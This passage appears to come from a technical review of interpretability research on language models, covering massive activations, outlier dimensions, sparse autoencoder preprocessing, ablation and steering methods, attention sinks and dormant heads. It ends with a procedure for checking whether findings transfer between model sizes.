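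One correction penalizes the sum of the coefficients, which is 100 for the pair of features above and 60 for the single one. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of matched top features from 6% to 95% and changed sparsity and error by less than 1%. The number of partly aligned features grew from 65 to 1,307 per dictionary, but they became much more consistent between seeds.

A second correction, which the paper calls a bypass, subtracts the PC1 component before training and adds it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of matched top features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The bypass requires retraining and leaves one number per token that no feature in the dictionary explains. Automatic descriptions of the top features became more accurate in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

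For an existing dictionary, researchers can leave features aligned with PC1 out of the ranking. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of the features and needs no retraining, but it does not improve the reconstruction.

The choice of features matters when researchers use them to change a model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model between "is" and "are" by editing five features chosen from the top 50. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the standard ranking but worked in 32% of cases with the filtered one. Features from bypass and standard dictionaries worked about equally well for classifying texts.

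### How published dictionaries treat extreme tokens

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) left start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens out of training and evaluation. For an instruction-tuned model, they also left out the fixed tokens that open the user's turn, because their activations have much larger norms. They divided each layer's activations by a single constant to make layers comparable, but this does not change how much one token counts relative to another.

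He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, kept the start-of-text token in the model's input but excluded its activations from training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the Gemma dictionaries to Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and also left out the special tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of dictionaries for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, instead leaves out activations with extreme norms.

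Others rescale each token separately. OpenAI did this for its GPT-2 dictionaries, and *ScopeSAE* (2026) subtracts the mean of each token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Every token's vector then has about the same length and counts equally in the loss. Restoring the original scale requires storing each token's mean and standard deviation.

Delisle and Tan tested dictionaries from these collections on the same text. The last column gives the unexplained share outside PC1 divided by the overall unexplained share, as a median over the tested dictionaries.

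| Model | Treatment in training | Error outside PC1 relative to overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | No special tokens | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 1B | No special tokens | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No special tokens | 1.02 |
| GPT-2 | Each token normalised | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 8B, all tokens | No extremely long vectors | 98.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, without extreme tokens | No extremely long vectors | about 1.03 |

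Leaving out special tokens works well for Llama 3.1 8B but less well for Gemma 3 1B, which must have a dominant direction at other tokens too. The median also doesn't show differences between layers. For example, the ratio is 1.56 in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B.

The Qwen dictionaries reconstruct ordinary tokens normally but cannot reconstruct the extreme ones, which were not in their training data. Each 128-token text contains one such token, or about 0.8% of all tokens. Anyone who replaces a model's activations with the dictionary's output has to leave the activations at those tokens unchanged.

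### Comparing the choices directly

Delisle and Tan also trained new dictionaries that differed only in preprocessing. Their comparison includes whitening, which rescales the principal components to have nearly equal variance. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) recommends whitening because it stops training from favouring directions with high variance. Each cell of the table gives the share of variance outside PC1 that the dictionary leaves unexplained, then the model's loss when the dictionary's output replaces the original activations. Both measures include all tokens.

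| Preprocessing | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7%; 4.11 | 32.3%; 2.50 | 19.8%; 3.04 |
| PC1 bypass, same total budget | 13.4%; 4.12 | 20.2%; 2.47 | 19.5%; 3.04 |
| Each token normalised | 13.8%; 4.13 | 47.4%; 2.66 | 19.5%; 3.04 |
| Whitening | 13.4%; 4.14 | 19.6%; 2.46 | 20.0%; 3.04 |
| Extreme tokens left out of training | 7,687%; 5.32 | 25,329%; 2.87 | 2,427%; 3.77 |

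The bypass and whitening help most in Qwen, where PC1 is most dominant. However, whitening increased Qwen's overall squared error (not shown in the table) to 2.4 times the standard value, because it reduces the penalty for errors along PC1 during training. Normalising each token made little difference in GPT-2 and Gemma, but made Qwen's dictionary clearly worse.

The huge errors in the last row come from the extreme tokens. Excluding these tokens from training does not always help, even on the remaining tokens. On those, it lowered GPT-2's error outside PC1 from 13.6% to 13.4% but raised Qwen's from 27.8% to 34.3%. The team that proposed the bypass ran the comparison, using three seeds and fairly small dictionaries.

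### Outlier dimensions that favour frequent words

These corrections change how researchers measure activations or train on them, but they leave the outliers in the model. Removing outlier dimensions from the model itself can remove a function it uses. Macocco and colleagues found that in five of eight models, the outlier dimensions of the last layer raise the probability of frequent words.

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector with a learned vector for that token. The score is the sum of a part from the outlier dimensions and a part from the rest. In Pythia-12B, 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of "the", even in contexts where the model correctly predicts another word, such as "States". By itself, adding 5 to a word's score multiplies its odds by about 150. When a rarer word fits better, the other 5,084 dimensions have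 to outweigh this addition.

The table shows each model's accuracy at predicting the next token for 50,000 text fragments, and how many different tokens it predicted, before and after the team set the outlier dimensions to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, before → after | Different tokens predicted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
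| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% → 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% → 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |

In the first five models, predictions became more varied and less accurate, as expected after removing a preference for common words. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. When the team kept only the outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B, the model predicted "the" or "a" for about 41% of the fragments and was still right 4.7% of the time.

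A coordinate can therefore be useful even if its value carries little information about the context. A constant preference for "the" improves the accuracy of text prediction by up to 18 points in these five models. The same constant interferes with comparing the meanings of two words, so it is right to remove it by standardising when making that comparison.

A model can favour frequent words without relying on outlier dimensions. Early in training, at step 500, Pythia-12B already predicted frequent words too often, but it had only one outlier dimension in the last layer, and removing it had no effect. Most of the outliers appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions nearly cancel, and removing these dimensions does little harm. Stable-12B depends heavily on its outlier dimensions, but they favour no particular words, and Macocco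 and colleagues could not say what they do.

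## Effects on ablation, attention maps and the transfer of findings from small models

Macocco and colleagues set outlier dimensions to zero to learn what they do. This is an example of ablation, in which researchers replace part of a model's activations and measure how the output changes. The result depends on the replacement value, especially for outliers, because zero is far from any value they normally take.

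### Zero, mean and resampled values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation does damage. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing is harm caused by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers into states that never occurred in training.

Zeroing a massive activation does nearly all its damage through spoofing, which means giving later layers misleading input. The activation has almost the same value in every text, so zeroing it deletes little information. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, the first token has massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507, and its root mean square is about 46. Zeroing both values lowers the root mean square to 0.2, so normalisation raises the other 4,094 coordinates from about 0.004 to about 1. The next block then receives an ordinary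 word vector instead of the usual constant.

Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. No replacement chosen without looking at the input can do better, because the average damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, none of which does less damage than the best one. Any damage such a replacement does beyond that of the best constant is therefore spoofing. They tested this in the smallest GPT-2, on sentences where the model has to name the right one of two people. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as a resampled value and 33% as much as the mean.

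For massive activations, the mean is close to the best constant to replace them with. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, Owen and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.26 when they replaced the activations with their mean, the same as in the unchanged model, and more than 18,000 when they replaced them with zero. But they averaged first tokens separately from later ones. Averaging over all 1,024 tokens of a text in which the first token's value is 2,557 would give a mean of about 2.7. Using that mean at the first token would be almost the same as setting the activation to zero.

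Resampling replaces an activation with its value on another input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) recommends this partly because each replacement occurs naturally in the model and so is more likely to preserve its outliers. The replacement has to come from the same kind of token, for the same reason as with the mean.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean replacement and resampling delete only what varies across inputs and preserve what is constant. They can test whether a coordinate carries information about the text, but not whether the model depends on the coordinate's constant value. Zeroing can show that it does, but this is not evidence that the coordinate stores information.

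The choice of ablation method also affects the search for circuits, the sets of components that a model uses for a task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation required keeping more components to preserve performance. Massive activations may be one reason. The feed-forward block in the second layer of LLaMA2-7B creates them in every text, so zeroing that block would make it look essential to any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation for its main experiments and repeated them with mean ablation as a check.

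Leaving out the start-of-text token is an ablation that is easy to overlook. Barbero and colleagues found that a model trained with this token always in first position loses its attention sink when the token is missing, while a model trained without the token forms a sink at whatever token comes first. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B when they omitted the token.

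### Clamping three coordinates in three models

A July 2026 experiment in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* tested whether the coordinates that carry massive activations cause the attention sink. It set three coordinates to zero or to their median for the layer, at every token and between all layers. The table gives the average attention to the first token and the cross-entropy loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

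| Model | Normalisation | Clamped coordinates | Attention to first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm | 138, 378, 447 | 54.7% → 55.0% | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | LayerNorm | 130, 357, 966 | 64.0% → 71.3% | 3.4 → 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | RMSNorm | 788, 1384, 4062 | 67.5% → 4.9% | 3.2 → 14.1 |

Clamping three random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18. All three models therefore depend on the large coordinates, but clamping those removed the attention sink only in Llama. It also raised Llama's loss above about 11.8, the loss from guessing uniformly over its vocabulary.

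The attention that Llama's sink had received spread across many tokens rather than moving to another particular one. The entropy of the attention weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over 46 tokens instead of 4. Attention from each token to itself and to the previous token hardly changed. The study also estimated how strongly repeated application of a head's attention pattern can amplify differences between tokens, on a scale where 1 means no amplification. The estimate rose from 1.41 to 7.44 in Llama and changed much less in the other two models.

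The study concludes that whether massive activations cause sinks depends on the architecture, and that models with RMSNorm and fully rotary position encoding use a few coordinates to create the sink, while LayerNorm models create it in other ways. However, Llama is also about 20 times larger than Pythia-410m, so the effects of architecture and size cannot be separated with only three models. Repeating the clamping experiment on a large LayerNorm model, such as Pythia-12B, and a small RMSNorm model, such as LLaMA-3.2-1B, would help separate them. The experiment also used only eight text sequences.

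The losses are hard to attribute to massive activations alone, because the clamp also changed the coordinates at ordinary tokens. Owen and colleagues showed that zeroing only the massive activations in GPT-2 barely affects perplexity. Most of GPT-2's increase in loss may therefore come from changing these coordinates at other tokens, where they could act as outlier dimensions.

GPT-2's sink depends partly on its large coordinates. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel kept the three largest coordinates out of the key computation without changing the residual stream. Average attention to the first token fell from 56.3% to 36.7%, while blocking three random coordinates had no effect. This result may differ from the clamping result because clamping the stream also changes normalisation, which enlarges the first token's remaining coordinates, and these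 may keep its key distinctive. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Copying activations between prompts

In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one prompt's run into another's to find where the model stores the difference between the prompts. The tokens in the prompts have to line up, so *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models process drug names, kept only sets of prompts with the same number of tokens, which left 168 sets.

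Matching prompts for length is not enough in models where delimiters carry massive activations, because the delimiters may be in different positions. For example, if each word is one token, the first full stop is the third token in "It rained. We stayed home" and the fourth in "We stayed home. It rained". In LLaMA2-7B, copying the fourth token's vector from the second prompt into the first would put massive activations on "We", and the output would change partly because the model would have an extra attention sink.

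An intervention on a speech-recognition model based on Llama supports this prediction. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that rotating an ordinary token's vector towards that of the start-of-text token gave the ordinary token massive activations and made it a sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) found a similar effect when it swapped the start-of-text token with the sixteenth token in three models. The start-of-text token remained a sink in its new position, and the token now in first place became one too.

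The tokens to check depend on the model. In LLaMA2-70B, Sun and colleagues (2024) found massive activations at the first token, at delimiters and at words such as "and". In Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Falcon-7B, Owen and colleagues found them even at words such as "polished" and "cold". It is therefore safer to measure where the extreme tokens are in both prompts and exclude any position where only one prompt has an extreme token.

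### Steering strength

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to the residual stream. Because activations differ in size between layers and models, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength relative to each token's own length:

h′ = h + α·‖h‖·v,

where v is a direction of length 1 and α runs from 0 to 1. In the LLaMA2-7B example, an ordinary token with entries around 0.2 has a length of 12.8, and the first token has a length of 2,968. With α = 0.5, the formula adds a vector of length 6.4 to the ordinary token and one of length 1,484 to the first.

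If the added direction is at right angles to the original vectors, it makes up a fifth of the squared length at both tokens after normalisation. That is the intended effect at an ordinary token, but at the first token it disturbs a vector that the model uses as a constant, and the sink's value vector may no longer be small. Every later token that attends to the sink would then also receive some of the steering direction. Steering only the tokens after the first avoids this, unless some of those tokens also have massive activations.

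Massive activations can also distort averages. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) scales each steering vector to the length of the mean activation over all tokens in the dataset. If the dataset consisted of 100-token texts and the mean included first tokens like those in the LLaMA2-7B example, those tokens would add a vector of length 30 to the mean, more than twice the length of an ordinary token's vector. With 1,000-token texts, they would add a vector of length only 3. The method would therefore steer more strongly when the dataset's texts are shorter.

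Comparisons between models can also be misleading. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama needed much lower steering factors than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, and suggested Qwen's larger activation norms as an explanation. Based on figures from Raman and colleagues, massive activations are about 30 times larger in Qwen2.5-7B than in LLaMA3.1-8B, so a mean norm that included the first token would exaggerate the difference, which using the median norm over tokens would avoid.

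### Attention weights and value vectors

An attention map shows how much weight each token gives to every other, but a large weight does not always mean a large flow of information. The length of a token's contribution to a head's output is its weight times the length of its value vector. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports both the weights and the value vector lengths for a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. The table shows one early layer. The last column is the product of the first two, which is only a rough upper limit because the values are medians and vectors in different directions partly cancel.

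| Tokens | Share of attention | Length of value vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of text | 78.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Language | 11.2% | 6.19 | 0.69 |
| Image | 1.2% | 12.50 | 0.15 |

The language tokens receive a seventh of the attention that the start-of-text token does, but may contribute more to the output.

If massive activations make an attention sink's value vector nearly constant, the sink passes little information about the word at its position to later tokens, even when the vector is large. A researcher can test for information flow by changing the word and checking whether the sink's contribution to later tokens changes.

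### Heads that are idle on some texts

A head that attends mainly to a sink on some inputs may still be important on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a small artificial task. Each next character in a sequence is chosen according to fixed probabilities, except after one of three trigger characters, when the character before the trigger is repeated.

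Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a single head on this task. At trigger characters, the head attended to the previous character and copied it. At all other characters, it attended to the start-of-text token, whose value vector was small. Removing the head ruined the copying but left the other predictions unchanged. They call the head active at trigger characters and dormant at the others.

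They attribute the pattern to a feedback loop during training. When the head has nothing useful to add, training shifts attention to the token with the smallest value vector, and the more attention that token receives, the more training shrinks that vector. In a simplified model with a small constant value, they prove that the sink's attention score grows as half the logarithm of training time.

The same happens in a large model, LLaMA2-7B, where head 25 of layer 16 (counting from 0) is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on computer code. Zeroing its output hardly changed the loss on Wikipedia but raised it substantially on code. Someone who tested the head only on prose would wrongly conclude that the head is unnecessary.

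Induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, also switch depending on the input. The study with the clamping experiment found that they attend mostly to the first token on ordinary text. When GPT-2 received a random sequence of tokens twice, these heads gave 84% to 93% of their attention to the matching positions during the second copy. Pythia-410m and Llama 3 8B showed the same switch, but its correlation with how strongly a head performs induction was weaker in Llama (0.18) than in the other two models (about 0.43).

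In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 scores for recognising dormant heads in 14 models. For each score, they zeroed the heads it marked as dormant on the current input, then measured accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test. With the best score for each model, they could zero about 12% of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Scoring heads by their attention to the first token identified less than 5% of heads. The most reliable score was the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer.

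The gap between 5% and 12% is somewhat inflated, because the alternative score was the best of 11 for each model, picked on the same test. Still, attention to the first token is also a less stable criterion for selecting heads than output length. To select 15% of heads in an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model, the attention threshold had to be 0.077 on one test and 0.265 on another, while the output-length threshold changed only from 0.457 to 0.435.

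*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) prunes dormant heads but notes that the sink token may remain important to the whole model even when some of the heads attending to it can be removed.

### The same analysis at several sizes

Dettmers warned researchers not to generalise between models below and above 6.7 billion parameters. The most direct way to test this warning is to run the same analysis on models of several sizes and check whether outliers change the result. Few studies do this, and their results don't suggest a boundary at 6.7 billion parameters.

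Sandoval-Segura and colleagues applied their scores to five Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1%.

| Model | Chosen by attention to first token | Chosen by best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |

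Neither column follows a steady trend. The distributions of most scores were similar from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters but different at 14 billion, where attention to the first token was closer to that of Llama models than to that of smaller Qwen models. A finding about attention from the 0.5-billion model might therefore hold at 7 billion but fail at 14 billion. Size may not be the cause, because the models may also differ in their number of training tokens, which the developers have not published for each size.

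Conclusions about the importance of massive activations may not transfer even between models of the same family. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing these activations raises perplexity from 8.05 to 101.73 in Gemma 2 2B, but by only about 11% in Gemma 2 9B. By contrast, Delisle and Tan found that unstable features in sparse autoencoders are about as common in small Pythia models as in large ones.

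In one case where a result failed to transfer, the outlier coordinates were clearly involved. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses an averaged form of attention to predict how representations change through a model. The prediction failed only in Llama-3.2-3B, at one early feed-forward block whose output was concentrated in the coordinates that carry massive activations.

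The errors were largest at tokens such as delimiters, but the study rejected the explanation that these tokens carried massive activations. They received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as content words, as sinks would, but their median magnitude in the massive-activation coordinates was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for content words, and there was no separate group with extreme values. An error in the outlier coordinates is therefore not enough to show that massive activations caused it.

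Dettmers was right that researchers should not assume findings transfer from models below 6.7 billion parameters to models above it, but the same caution applies to two models on the same side of that threshold. Extrapolating from several small models, as he proposed, would not predict which tokens carry massive activations either. In LLaMA2, massive activations appear on the first token and the first delimiter at 7 billion parameters, only on the first token at 13 billion, and on many kinds of token at 70 billion.

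### Moving from a small model to a large one

A researcher who wants to know whether a result from a small model holds in a larger one could proceed as follows:

1. **Locate the extremes in both models.** Use the same texts and each model's usual start-of-text token. For every layer and token, record the largest magnitude, the median and the coordinate of the largest value. Include delimiters and ordinary words, and compare ratios instead of absolute sizes.
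2. **Find the sinks separately, from attention weights.** Large values can be a poor guide to the sink token, as Su and colleagues found in models that mix linear and full attention. Record the length of each sink's value vector as well.
3. **Repeat the analysis under three conditions.** Run it on all tokens, then without the extreme tokens, then with the outlier coordinates held at their means. Compute separate means for first tokens, other extreme tokens and ordinary tokens. If the models differ only in the first condition, outliers probably explain the difference.
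4. **Add controls to every intervention.** Compare zeroing with mean replacement and with resampling from the same kind of token. Change an equal number of random coordinates, and also move the same token's vector by an equal distance in a random direction, since random coordinates match the outliers in number but not in size.
5. **Test attention heads on several kinds of text.** Prose, code and repeated random sequences are a reasonable minimum, because a head can be dormant on any one of them.
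6. **Include two more models.** One should come from the same family and have an intermediate size, and the other should match the large model's size but come from a different family. If the result changes as much between families as between sizes, parameter count is probably not the main reason.
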